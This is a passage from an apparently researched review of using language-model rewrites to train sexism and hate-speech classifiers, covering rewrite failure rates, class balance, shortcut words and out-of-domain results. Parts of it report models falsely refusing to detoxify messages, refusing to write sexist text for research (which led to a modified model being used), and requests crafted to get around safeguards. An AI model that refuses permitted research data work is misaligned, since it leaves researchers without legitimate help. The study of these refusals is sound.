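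### Label-flipping with newer models

Newer models presumably follow editing instructions better than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the available tests suggest that the next generation still sometimes failed to flip the label. These tests mostly use film reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences rather than abusive text.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, generated rewrites with five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and asked 90 people to label a sample of them. People judged that between 42% and 73% of the film-review rewrites had the intended label, depending on the model and the method. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did worse on these reviews than the version with 8 billion, under both methods.

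They also tested whether another model could replace the human check. The best automatic judge's estimate of how many rewrites had flipped differed from people's by almost 23 percentage points on average. Judges unrelated to the model writing the text, and with no extra training on the dataset, matched people most often. Judges with that extra training were better at the ordinary classification task but worse at recognising successful flips, so the abuse classifier being improved is a poor choice for checking its own training data.

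A model can also revise a rewrite that fails to change a classifier's prediction. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) ran a classifier on each rewrite and returned it to the model with feedback until the prediction changed or the attempts ran out. On news articles, Llama 3.3 changed the predicted topic 42% of the time with a single simple prompt and 90% of the time with this loop. But the loop's rewrites were less similar to the originals, with average similarity falling from 0.71 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

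These figures count changes in a classifier's prediction, which is useful for explaining that classifier but not for producing training data, where the correct label has to change. If a sexism classifier relies on the word "women", the loop can change the prediction by deleting that word, even if the text is still contemptuous. It would be safer to have a person, or at least an independent model, decide whether the correct label has changed.

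### Refusals in each direction

Language models also sometimes decline to write or edit abusive text. At first sight, refusals in 2023 did not skew the rewrites in either direction. Sen and colleagues kept a ChatGPT rewrite for 5,679 of 5,759 harmless originals and 6,409 of 6,503 hateful ones, about 98.6% of each.

The count for flips to harmful is too high, though, because it includes some refusals. The researchers searched for refusals using the phrase "As a language model", but ChatGPT had many other ways of declining, and they acknowledge that their filter missed some. Four of the five "hateful" rewrites with the lowest PVI are refusals, including one that recommends kindness and respect. The researchers also note that ChatGPT often declined but in many other cases wrote hateful text in response to the same prompt.

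Several newer models produce far less hateful text. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment that sent each model 1,836 requests for statements about particular groups. Half of the requests asked for negative statements, and some of them tried to get around the models' safeguards. GPT-4 wrote 312 hateful texts in the earlier experiment and none in the repeat, while GPT-3.5 fell from 1,079 to 455. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, also wrote none, but a Mistral model wrote 1,253. How often a model refuses therefore depends on its developer as well as its age.

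Models also refuse some requests to remove hate. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to make hateful and offensive messages inoffensive while preserving their meaning. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32% depending on the model and dataset, counting replies that did the task but added moral advice. Messages about nationality made up 1.63 times as large a share of the refusals as of the data. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex, so refusals are probably less of an obstacle for sexism than for other kinds of abuse.

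A reply can succeed in that experiment without making the text harmless. For example, even the politest version of "women are usually not as smart as men" is sexist if it preserves the meaning.

These results suggest that many current models refuse to rewrite text as harmful much more often than they refuse to rewrite it as harmless. Even with a refusal rate of 32%, most originals get a rewrite, while some models wrote no hateful text at all. The comparison is rough because Becker and colleagues requested new statements rather than small edits, and neither study tried both directions on the same texts.

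Refusals also affect the mix of rewrites. If a model refuses more often when a message attacks a religion, the data will contain too few rewrites about religion. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar problem with newly generated abuse, which often reflects a model's tendency to avoid certain kinds of harm. A team that needs harmless messages rewritten as harmful ones may have to use whichever models will do it, and its harmful and harmless rewrites may then differ in style as well as in label.

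### Generating new text instead of edits

Much of the work since 2024 uses language models to write new messages from scratch. These messages have no original, so they don't form pairs that differ in only a few words. They can still reduce a classifier's reliance on some shortcuts if researchers balance the collection carefully.

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example. Eight models wrote positive and negative statements about 34 groups, producing 791,283 usable texts. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable replies to 99.2% of requests, but Claude 3 Haiku to only 12.3%. Six automatic judges labelled each text, and it counted as hateful if at least four agreed that it was. In a sample of 400 texts, these labels matched the majority of three human annotators 87% of the time.

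Only 14% of the texts were hateful. From the full collection, the researchers drew a training set of 67,452 texts with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts about each group. As a result, a group's name alone doesn't predict the label. The same is true of pairs of original and rewritten texts when the edits keep the name.

Training on this set raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on four outside datasets from 70.7% to 78.4%. The starting figure is for the model before any training on this task, so human-written data might have produced some of the same gain. The results for classifiers already trained on hate speech are more informative. The average for one of them, trained on Vidgen and colleagues' texts, rose from 75.2% to 77.3%. But all of that gain came from the one test dataset written by language models, where the score rose by 8.4 points. The average on the three datasets written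 by people stayed at 73.8%.

Using eight models instead of one to write 10,000 training texts about five groups raised average F1 by 3.9 points. Vidgen and colleagues had found that a classifier partly learns the habits of individual annotators, and it probably learns the habits of individual language models too.

*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) avoids asking a language model for abuse. Its language model writes only neutral messages, and a smaller network, trained on real abuse, generates the toxic ones. Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts the smaller network to make its output less similar in meaning to the neutral messages. The other adjusts it so that a second network, which learns to tell real messages from generated ones, is more likely to classify its output as real abuse of the intended kind.

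On four datasets with half of the original training data removed, the generated texts raised BERT's average macro F1 from 53.2 to 55.2 and RoBERTa's from 55.2 to 57.3. These were in-domain tests, so they don't show whether the method reduces reliance on shortcuts. Abuse generated with GPT-4o gave averages of 53.2 for BERT and 55.6 for RoBERTa, while translating real abusive messages into German and back gave 54.7 and 56.3. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the abuse GPT-4o writes too mild to be useful.

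For sexism, the closest study is *From Measurement Instruments to Data* (Birkenmaier, Roth and Sen, 2024). The researchers gave models descriptions of the four kinds of sexist content that Samory and colleagues had derived from psychological questionnaires, along with sample statements, and asked for sexist tweets. In some versions they also supplied a real message and asked the model to make it sexist with as few changes as possible. If the original message was harmless, this was a flip to harmful. Standard versions of Llama 3 refused to write sexist tweets at all, so the researchers used a modified version for that part of the study.

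They then replaced more and more of the human-labelled training data with generated text, keeping the total at 1,938 messages. On outside datasets, the average macro F1 was 0.58 with either human data alone or 30% generated text, but fell to 0.54 at 70% and 0.44 at 100%. Adding the descriptions from the questionnaires made little consistent difference, perhaps partly because questionnaire statements are polite. The same approach worked better for sorting political texts by topic, where a model trained on 70% generated text did as well on outside texts as one trained only on human data.

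This is a weak result for generated sexism, but it isn't a direct test of rewrites. The researchers replaced human data instead of adding to it and did not test pairs of originals and rewrites. They suggest that counterfactual rewrites may suit sexism better.

### A procedure for checking machine rewrites

With failure rates like these, people still have to confirm the labels, but the models can do most of the writing and automatic screens can remove the obvious failures. A workable procedure has four steps.

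1. **Generate.** Give the model the definition of sexism or hate speech that the human raters will use, with examples of good and bad edits. One of the bad examples should be a reversed stereotype, like the sentence about risk. Request several rewrites of each original, if possible from more than one model, and record which model wrote each one.

2. **Filter.** Remove unchanged texts and refusals. Searching for set phrases isn't enough. In PersonaHate, a second filter identified a further 8.6% of replies as disguised refusals after a keyword search had removed the obvious ones. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports better results from a language model that judges whether the reply could itself be a social media post. Count the refusals by target group and direction, so that gaps in the data are visible. Edit distance and PVI can then put the most doubtful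 rewrites at the front of the queue.

3. **Have people confirm the label.** At least two people should label each rewrite independently, without seeing the original or the intended label, and a third should settle disagreements. It helps to mix in unedited messages. Raters who know that every text is supposed to be harmless may stop looking for sexism. Once they have settled the label, someone should compare the rewrite with its original and check that the edit is no larger than necessary.

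4. **Discard.** Drop every rewrite that kept its original's label, and every one that raters can't agree on. Relabelling a failed flip as sexist would make it a correct training example, but it would no longer be a counterfactual rewrite, and it would change the class balance. At the failure rates of ChatGPT in 2023, a team that wanted 1,000 valid rewrites would have had to check about 1,160 for sexism and 1,720 for hate speech.

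## Mixing the rewrites into the training data: label balance and what one direction leaves uncorrected

Once people have confirmed the labels, the rewrites can go into the training data. If every rewrite turns an abusive text into a harmless one, the proportion of harmless texts rises, which makes the classifier less likely to flag a text. The rewrites also weaken some shortcut features much more than others. A researcher can correct for the change in proportion with simple arithmetic, but the uneven weakening is harder to fix because it depends on which texts have a counterpart with the opposite label.

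### How much the balance shifts

For their 2021 sexism experiments, Sen and colleagues had 1,244 sexist and 1,610 non-sexist originals to train on, so 43.6% of the texts were sexist. They kept one rewrite per original, 912 in total. Adding all of these to the non-sexist class would cut the sexist share to 33.0%.

Adding rewrites in both directions does not necessarily have this effect. The hate-speech data in the same experiments had 6,524 hateful and 5,767 harmless originals. Adding all the available rewrites, 5,096 hateful and 5,852 harmless, brings the totals to 11,620 hateful and 11,619 harmless texts. Adding only the harmless rewrites would cut the hateful share from 53.1% to 36.0%.

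The effect on a classifier is easiest to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.50 and negative below that. In logistic regression, a message's log-odds of being sexist are the total of its word weights plus a constant. If the share of sexist texts falls and nothing else changes, training lowers the constant, and every message's log-odds fall by the same amount. For the 912 rewrites, that amount is

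ln(1,610 / 2,522) = −0.45

A message that scored 0.50 would now score 0.39. Any message that used to score between 0.50 and 0.61 would fall below the usual threshold of 0.50, so the classifier would no longer flag it.

This shift is small compared with the one every abuse classifier already faces. On a platform where 1% of messages are sexist, the same arithmetic would lower the log-odds by 4.3 relative to training data that is 43.6% sexist, so a score of 0.50 would correspond to a true probability of about 1.3%. Anyone who deploys such a classifier has to choose a new threshold anyway.

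The calculation assumes that the proportions of the classes may change but the mix of texts within each class stays the same, an assumption set out in *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021). The 912 additions would satisfy it if they were a random sample of ordinary non-sexist tweets. Rewrites break the assumption because they resemble the sexist originals, apart from the few words that the editor changed.

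Suppose that 30% of the sexist originals mention football, but only 5% of the non-sexist ones do, and that the editors leave football alone. Before the rewrites are added, 82% of the football texts are sexist. Afterwards only 51% are, a fall in log-odds of 1.48. Now suppose that cooking appears in 5% of the sexist originals and 30% of the non-sexist ones. The sexist share of the cooking texts falls only from 11.4% to 10.5%, a fall in log-odds of 0.09. A single correction of 0.45 is too small for football and too large for cooking.

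### Restoring the balance

The usual way to keep the labels balanced is to replace some originals with rewrites. Samory and colleagues removed one non-sexist original for each rewrite they added, so that the training data was 50% sexist originals, 25% non-sexist originals and 25% rewrites. They kept originals in half of the non-sexist class so that the classifier would not learn to recognise the crowdworkers' wording. Sen and colleagues used the same proportions for sexism. For hate speech, where they had rewrites in both directions, they used half originals and half rewrites.

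Substitution also makes for a fair experiment, because if the augmented and unaugmented training sets have the same size and balance, a difference in results must come from which texts they contain. However, it wastes 988 non-sexist originals, since with 1,244 sexist originals, the largest set in these proportions has only 622 non-sexist originals and 622 rewrites.

The recipe keeps the label balance constant only if the comparison data is balanced too. Samory and colleagues balanced both. Sen and colleagues describe their unaugmented sexism classifiers as trained on the originals, which were 43.6% sexist, while the training data for the augmented ones was 50% sexist. If they didn't balance the originals first, this difference alone would shift the augmented classifiers' scores towards "sexist" by 0.26 in log-odds, enough to raise a score of 0.50 to 0.56. That could explain a small part of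 the additional wrongful flags that Sen and colleagues reported in 2022.

A researcher who wants to keep all the data can change how much each text counts. *Solving the Class Imbalance Problem Using a Counterfactual Method for Data Augmentation* (Temraz and Keane, 2021) reviews this and other methods. Cost-sensitive training gives errors on the rarer class more weight. In this case, counting every error on a sexist text 1.57 times would restore the original balance. Oversampling has a similar effect by repeating texts from the rarer class, but the copies add no new information, and the classifier may memorise them. Undersampling discards texts from the larger class, possibly including useful ones.

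A researcher can also leave the training data alone and move the threshold. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that, with two classes, this is equivalent to correcting the scores for the change in balance. In the sexism example, the researcher would flag messages that score above 0.39 instead of 0.50. The class counts may not give the best correction, though. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues for using a model's own predictions to estimate the balance it has effectively learned. It is safer to choose the threshold on a labelled sample of the messages the classifier will classify in use.

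None of these repairs gives the classifier new information about a particular shortcut. Moving the threshold, for example, doesn't change how the classifier ranks messages. If it ranks a harmless tweet about football above a sexist tweet about cooking, any threshold that flags the sexist tweet will also flag the harmless one.

### Which class to enlarge

Outside abuse detection, researchers usually add artificial examples to the smaller class. Temraz and Keane did this with counterfactuals on 25 datasets that contained no text, and their method was competitive with standard ways of generating extra examples. In abuse data, the smaller class is normally the harmful one. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), harmless texts far outnumber hate speech even when researchers search for hateful content. The equivalent of Temraz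 and Keane's method would therefore be to rewrite harmless texts as harmful ones. Rewriting only harmful texts as harmless ones enlarges the class that is already larger.

Some recent results suggest that this choice matters. On a dataset that divides sexism into eleven types, *Explaining Matters* (2025) reached a macro F1 of 0.60 when it generated new text for only five under-represented types, compared with 0.56 when it did so for all eleven. This supports filling gaps in general, but it doesn't test the direction of label flipping, because the texts were new rather than rewritten and every type was a form of sexism. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found that counterfactual data slightly improved overall F1 but sometimes made the class imbalance worse.

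The starting balance can also be the other way round. In *Labels or Input?*, Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) worked with hateful memes, which combine a picture and a caption. They refused on ethical grounds to generate hateful content, so they flipped memes only from hateful to harmless. They selected memes with a harmless picture and a hateful caption, had a language model write a neutral caption and had an image model redraw the meme. This produced 2,479 harmless memes. They then balanced the classes by randomly discarding memes from the larger one.

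The sizes of their datasets imply that hateful memes were in the majority before the rewrites, so the rewrites let them keep roughly 900 hateful memes they would otherwise have discarded. The augmented training set was 16% larger than the original. Weighted F1, which gives more weight to the larger class, rose for nine of the ten models, by 1.7 points for the best. But there was no comparison set of equal size, so part of the gain may have come from having more memes of both kinds.

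A dataset whose labels are balanced overall can still be unbalanced within subsets. For example, a training set could be half sexist and half harmless while nine in ten of the texts that contain "women" are sexist. According to *PersonaHate*, many hate-speech datasets are skewed across groups as well as labels. To prevent a word from predicting the label, researchers have to balance the labels among the texts that contain that word, and the direction of the rewrites matters most for this step.

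### Shortcuts that the edits leave alone

A simple calculation illustrates what each direction can correct. It is not a published result, and it assumes that the editors leave the feature in question untouched and that the texts they edit are a random sample of their class.

If a word unrelated to sexism, such as "football", occurs in a share *a* of the sexist originals and a share *b* of the harmless ones, the likelihood ratio *a*/*b* measures how strongly the word points to sexism. The word is a false sign of sexism if the ratio is above 1, a false sign of harmlessness if it is below 1, and no help in predicting the label if it is exactly 1. A classifier that treats words as independent of one another gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of its ratio.

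Now apply the substitution recipe. The sexist class still consists only of originals, so the word occurs there at rate a. Half of the harmless class consists of harmless originals, where the rate is b, and the other half consists of edited sexist texts, where the rate is still a. The average for the harmless class is (a + b)/2, and the ratio becomes

a / ((a + b)/2) = 2a / (a + b)

With an even mix of originals and rewrites in both directions, the sexist class also contains harmless texts rewritten to be sexist. The word then occurs at rate (a + b)/2 in both classes, so the ratio is 1.

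| | a | b | No rewrites | Only flips to harmless | Only flips to harmful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sign of sexism | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| False sign of innocence | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1 |

When texts are flipped only from sexist to harmless, the ratio of a false sign of sexism can't exceed 2, however rare the word is in harmless originals. The ratio of a false sign of innocence has no such limit. It stays close to zero because a word that is rare in sexist originals is also rare in their rewrites. The rewrites can at most double this ratio, and only by displacing half of the harmless originals. On a logarithmic scale, the example in the table loses 70% of its strength as a false sign of sexism but only 30% as a false sign of innocence.

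Adding only harmless rewrites of sexist messages should mainly reduce wrongful flags caused by irrelevant words. It does much less for sexist messages that a classifier misses because they contain words it associates with harmless text. If nearly all the cooking tweets in the training data are harmless, a tweet that demeans a woman while discussing a recipe may still get through. Rewriting harmless tweets into sexist ones would supply examples like this.

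The asymmetry arises from harmless originals that have no sexist counterpart, so a researcher could avoid it without writing abuse by dropping them all and training only on sexist originals and their rewrites. Every word the editors left untouched would then have a ratio of 1. But the classifier would never see an ordinary harmless message, and it could separate the classes by traces of the editing, as BERT often could with the film reviews.

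These traces are a problem in the standard mix as well. Suppose a phrase occurs in 2% of originals of either class, a ratio of 1, but in 20% of rewrites. Under the substitution recipe, it occurs in 2% of sexist texts and 11% of harmless ones, so the ratio falls to 0.18. Flips to harmless thus turn the editors' habits into false signs that a text is harmless. In the meme dataset, every redrawn picture has a harmless label, so a model might learn that pictures with the look of that image generator are harmless. Flips in both directions cancel such traces, provided that the same editors or models write both kinds in the same style.

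The closest published theory is in *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which argues that in a dataset meant to test language understanding, no word should predict the label on its own. If the original data is biased, and if the words, the edits and the label changes are all independent, a set of edited texts can meet this standard in only two ways. Editors can change every feature of every text, which is impractical, or they can flip the label in half of their edits and keep it in the other half.

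The theory concerns the edited texts alone, so it does not conflict with the ratio of 1 in the table, where every edit flips the label. In that case, the words that editors leave alone become associated with the opposite label in the edited set, and they become uninformative only once the originals are mixed back in. The theory fits two collections in the paper. Among edited yes/no questions, where the label flipped 43% of the time for the typical word, almost no word still predicted the answer. Among edited film reviews, where every label flipped, words predicted the label about as often as before.

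Gardner and colleagues concede that no human editor could meet these independence assumptions, and they offer the result as a guideline. Following it for sexism would mean adding some edits that keep a sexist text sexist, such as changing "not as smart as men" to "not as clever as men". Traces of editing would then appear in both classes. These added texts would not correct false signs of innocence, because they would still have the topics of the sexist originals.

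### Words that the edits delete

The calculation so far assumes that editors leave the word alone, but most of the sexism edits changed a gendered word. If editors delete it with probability *d*, it remains in a share a(1 − d) of the rewrites, and its ratio becomes

2a / (a(1 − d) + b)

Suppose that 90% of sexist originals and 20% of harmless ones contain a gendered word, so that such words are 4.5 times as common in the sexist texts. Now add rewrites of the sexist texts, labelled harmless and equal in number to the harmless originals. If the editors always keep the gendered word, the ratio falls to 1.6. If they delete the word 80% of the time, the ratio rises to 4.7, and if they always delete it, to 9. In this example, when editors delete the word more than 78% of the time, the rewrites make the classifier associate gendered words with sexism more strongly than it did before.

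Adding rewrites in the other direction doesn't help if editors make them in the same way. If they also insert a gendered word into 80% of the harmless texts that lack one, the ratio is 4.6. It does help to ask editors to keep gendered words and change what the text claims about women or men, which they can do in either direction.

Samory and colleagues published word weights that allow a rough check on these predictions. They trained a logistic regression on tweets with and without substituted rewrites and listed the five strongest words for each class. If a word is missing from a list, its weight there is unpublished, but it can be no stronger than the weight of the fifth-ranked word.

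| Word | Weight without rewrites | Weight with rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| sexist | 3.83 | 4.57 |
| girl | 2.94 | 3.28 |
| women | 1.80 or less | 3.19 |
| man | 2.05 | 2.80 |
| rt | 2.89 | 1.63 or less |
| people | −1.11 | −1.77 |
| kid | −0.78 or weaker | −1.26 |
| person | −0.78 or weaker | −1.12 |
| love | −1.28 | −1.02 |
| kat | −1.07 | −0.89 or weaker |

The token "rt", which marks a retweet, has nothing to do with sexism, and editors had no reason to change it. Its weight fell by at least 44%. The word "love" is a similarly misleading sign that a text isn't sexist, since people can profess love for women and still demean them, but its weight fell by only 20%. This matches the asymmetry the calculation predicts, although two words are weak evidence.

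The gendered words shifted as they would if crowdworkers had often deleted them. "Women" entered the list of the five strongest signs of sexism, at 3.19. "People", "person" and "kid" became stronger signs of innocence, probably because the crowdworkers replaced gendered words with them. Samory and colleagues consider the new list better because its words are more general than "kat". They are more general, but neither "women" nor "people" is good evidence of whether a text is sexist.

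These weights come from a single dataset and a simple classifier. Each weight also depends on the other words in the vocabulary and on a penalty that keeps weights small, so they don't translate directly into likelihood ratios. A model like BERT could learn that "women" matters only in certain sentences.

### Genuine signs of sexism that editors leave alone

The formula for untouched words also applies to words that signal sexism. In the pair about commentating on sport, for example, the demand to exclude someone appears under both labels. This weakens the evidence in the training data that such demands are a sign of sexism, even though excluding women is what made the original sexist.

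*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) analyses this problem in a simple mathematical model. In the model, a text has genuine features, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and spurious features, whose relation to the label changes in new data. If editors change all the genuine features and nothing else, a linear classifier trained on the originals and rewrites gives the spurious ones no weight. If editors change only some of the genuine features, the classifier can't distinguish the rest from spurious ones. Under the paper's assumptions, training with such rewrites is worse than training without any if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

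They then tested the idea on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples, half of them rewrites made by a single type of edit, and tested it on pairs made by other types. After training on edits that only inserted words, it was 79% accurate on other insertions but 55% accurate on edits that added or removed a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples reached 75% and 69%, so training on the rewrites made the model less accurate on the negation edits.

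Rewrites can also strengthen an existing shortcut. In the unedited data for this task, sentences that contained a word like "not" tended to contradict the sentence they were paired with. The rewrites made that tendency stronger, apparently because inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. On examples with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 56% after training with the rewrites and 63% without them.

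These rewrites changed labels in more than one direction, so using both directions does not prevent repetitive editing. The two problems need separate remedies. Varied edits help a classifier learn more of what makes a text sexist, and rewriting harmless texts as harmful ones corrects what it wrongly treats as signs that a text is harmless.

### Failed rewrites push towards leniency

When a rewrite fails to make a sexist text harmless, the text is still labelled harmless. Under the substitution recipe, rewrites make up half of the harmless class. If 14% of them fail, as in the sample of ChatGPT's sexism rewrites, 7% of the harmless class is mislabelled sexist text.

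A set of 2,000 texts would then contain 70 sexist texts labelled harmless and 1,000 labelled sexist. If the 70 resembled the sexist texts in general, the damage would be limited, because a well-trained classifier would give a typical sexist message a probability of being sexist of about 0.93 instead of 1 and would still flag it.

But failures tend to concentrate in certain kinds of text, such as reversed stereotypes. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 sexist originals are polite stereotypes, and that 50 of the 70 failed rewrites are too. A third of the polite stereotypes in the training data are then labeled harmless. Sexism of this kind is already hard to detect, and the classifier would learn to miss more of it. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these messages, but it would also flag more harmless ones.

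With augmentation in both directions, some failed rewrites would leave harmless texts labelled sexist. These errors could partly offset the opposite kind in the overall number of flags, but both would still train the classifier on wrong labels. When texts are rewritten only from sexist to harmless, nothing offsets the push towards leniency. This is a strong reason to have people check those rewrites, even though they are less objectionable to write than sexist ones.

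### How many rewrites to add

Adding rewrites should weaken the false signs of sexism. In the calculation above, if rewrites make up a share *r* of the harmless class, the ratio can't exceed 1/*r*. The limit is 4 when rewrites are a quarter of the class and 2 when they are half. However, if the total size is fixed, each additional rewrite displaces a genuine harmless message and makes the editors' habits a more reliable clue to the label.

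Sen and colleagues' 2021 study tested the trade-off by replacing increasing shares of the original data with rewrites. As the share grew, the classifiers' in-domain scores fell steadily. Their out-of-domain scores rose at first and then fell, with the turning point differing between sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They concluded that about equal amounts of original and rewritten text work best, and they suspect that classifiers trained on too many rewrites learn cues specific to the rewrites. The loss of original texts could explain the decline just as well, since the experiment kept the total amount of data constant.

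This test used only logistic regression. BERT was trained with smaller shares of particular kinds of edit, and it generally did better on outside data when rewrites made up 20% of the training set rather than 10%, except on hate speech, where the improvement did not continue up to 20%. The best share for a current language model could be quite different, because such a model has already been trained on far more ordinary text.

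Joshi and He found a similar limit when they increased the amount of data instead of the share of rewrites. On the sentence-pair task, rewrites improved out-of-domain accuracy only while the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, the same number of ordinary examples did better. On a question-answering task, adding more rewrites lowered the out-of-domain score, probably because later rewrites mostly repeated the same types of edit. When they kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types, out-of-domain accuracy went up.

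Generated data may follow the same pattern. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes a study of financial text in which each batch of examples written by GPT-4 helped less than the one before. A limited budget is probably better spent on more kinds of edit than on more rewrites of the same kind.

A team can find a suitable share of rewrites by training several classifiers with different shares and comparing them on messages from another source. In-domain scores are unsuitable for this comparison because, in Sen and colleagues' test, they fell with every increase in the share of rewrites. A team that relied on them would never add any.

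## Testing whether the rewrites improve accuracy on new data

A classifier trained on rewrites usually gets better at labelling rewrites. Platforms and social scientists need to know whether it also gets better at labelling unedited messages, especially those from sources not in its training data. Most experiments on this question date from 2020 and 2021 and used logistic regression, BERT or RoBERTa. Their scores are a poor guide to how well current models perform, but the differences in score between training sets may be a better guide.

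### Sexist tweets and questionnaire statements

Samory and colleagues tested logistic regression, BERT and a small neural network that detects patterns in short sequences of words. They split their data at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, repeated this five times, and tested each classifier on two versions of the test set. In the second version, crowdworkers' rewrites replaced all the harmless tweets, so every harmless text had the topic and most of the wording of a sexist one.

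A logistic regression trained on unedited tweets scored about 90% macro F1 on the ordinary test but below 70% on the rewritten one, in which the harmless tweets were rewrites. Both tests were balanced, so random guessing would score about 50% on either. At least half of the classifier's advantage over guessing therefore came from differences between sexist and harmless tweets that the rewrites removed. After the researchers replaced a quarter of the training data with rewrites, the classifier did at least as well on the rewritten test as on the ordinary one.

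This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier could score well just by recognising the crowdworkers' wording. The same pool of crowdworkers wrote the rewrites for training and testing, and only the harmless texts in the rewritten test are rewrites. Half of the harmless training data is unedited tweets, which makes this shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The results on unedited tweets are more reassuring. Scores on the ordinary test rose slightly, though within the margin of error, and the classifiers caught between 1% and 10% more of the sexist originals, depending on the dataset. That is surprising because the rewrites added no sexist text. One possible reason is the extra weight the classifiers gave to words like "women", which would help them find sexist tweets but could also make them flag harmless ones.

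The hardest test used the statements from psychological questionnaires. BERT, the best of the models, scored 0.60 after training on a mixture of all the sources and 0.63 when the mixture included rewrites. The mixture contained some questionnaire statements, although Samory and colleagues call this an out-of-domain result. Training on the statements alone gave 0.72, so the rewrites closed about a quarter of the gap. They may have helped so little because crowdworkers rewrote only 72 of the 536 sexist statements, which left the classifier with few edited examples of polite sexism.

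The researchers also found that BERT made more errors on messages that the human raters disagreed about, on benevolent sexism, and on statements that approve of inequality. Training on rewrites made BERT better at separating sexist insults from insults that have nothing to do with sex.

### Equal amounts of data, tested on other sources

In their 2021 experiments, Sen and colleagues used only unedited texts for testing, because classifiers trained on rewrites tend to do well on rewrites. They kept the training sets the same size by replacing originals with rewrites, and trained each classifier five times. The outside test for sexism came from EXIST 2021, a competition on detecting sexism in social media. The one for hate speech consisted of 1,260 hateful and 1,740 harmless tweets from a collection about immigrants and women. These are the macro F1 scores, with the results for positive and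 negative reviews added for comparison:

| Task and classifier | In-domain, no rewrites | In-domain, with rewrites | Out-of-domain, no rewrites | Out-of-domain, with rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
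| Reviews, BERT | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Reviews, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Every classifier lost accuracy on data from its own source and gained accuracy on data from other sources. All the differences were statistically significant except logistic regression's in-domain losses on sexism and reviews. One would expect in-domain losses if the rewrites had weakened shortcut features, since a shortcut like "football" is useful in any test drawn from the same tweets.

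On the outside data for sexism, BERT's F1 for the sexist class rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Macro F1 is the average over the two classes, so F1 for the harmless class must have stayed at about 0.70. The whole improvement was therefore in the sexist class, although the rewrites were all harmless.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that flips to harmless mainly stop a classifier from relying on false signs of sexism. That should reduce wrongful flags, but an F1 as low as 0.42 suggests that the original BERT was missing a lot of sexism. There are at least two other explanations. The augmented training data may have had a larger share of sexist texts, which would make the augmented classifier slightly more likely to flag any text. The crowdworkers had also deleted many gendered words, so BERT may have learned to rely on those words more, and sexist messages from any source tend to contain them.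 In either case, some of the gain in accuracy could come with more wrongful flags. We can't tell these explanations apart from the published scores.

The gain was 0.10 for sexism, where all the rewrites were flips to harmless, and 0.03 for hate speech, where they went both ways. This difference also doesn't show that flipping in only one direction is better, because the two collections differ in almost everything else. The sexism originals were mostly tweets that researchers had found by searching for particular terms. Trained annotators wrote the hate-speech originals to fool a classifier, so those texts may have contained fewer shortcuts for the rewrites to correct.

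Sen and colleagues also tested the classifiers on in-domain texts they had altered without changing the labels. When they replaced words with synonyms, BERT's score on sexism fell from 0.84 to 0.78 when trained without rewrites and from 0.80 to 0.76 when trained with them. They conclude that training on rewrites makes classifiers no more fragile, but this doesn't hold for hate speech, where the score fell from 0.98 to 0.96 without rewrites and from 0.93 to 0.85 with them.

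### Which edits helped, and what the classifiers learned

To compare kinds of edit, Sen and colleagues trained BERT on datasets in which 10% to 20% of the examples were edits. The edits were all construct-driven, all construct-agnostic, or half of each. For sexism, the construct-driven edits gave the best macro F1 on outside data, especially when they made up more of the training data. For hate speech, the equal mix did best.

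For sexism, changing the gendered word seems to have worked better than changing something else. This fits the suspicion that BERT was learning to rely on gendered words. A rule based only on such words reached 73% macro F1 on one set of tweets, so relying on them can raise a score without making the classifier better at recognising sexism. A test set with many harmless messages about women would lower the score of a classifier that did this. We can't tell from the EXIST result whether BERT did.

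The researchers then ranked the words in their logistic regressions by weight and counted how many of the top ones were genuine signs of abuse. In the models trained without rewrites, the top 20 words included "football" for sexism and "wrong" for hate speech. In those trained with rewrites, more of the top words were gendered words or slurs.

However, Sen and colleagues counted every gendered word as a genuine sign of sexism, which makes the result partly circular. If editors delete gendered words, the classifier gives those words more weight, and this counts as progress in the analysis. The researchers acknowledge in their discussion of ethics that giving identity terms more weight can lead a classifier to flag harmless posts, such as those describing abuse the writer has received.

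A second count avoided this assumption. The researchers took words common in both the training and outside sources and kept the 100 that best predicted the outside labels. By this measure, the advantage of the rewrites was much smaller for sexism. For hate speech, the classifier trained without rewrites had more of these words once the count went far enough down the ranking. The list is rough, with "web" and "obama" among its signs of sexism, but the count gives little support to the claim that rewrites led classifiers to more general features.

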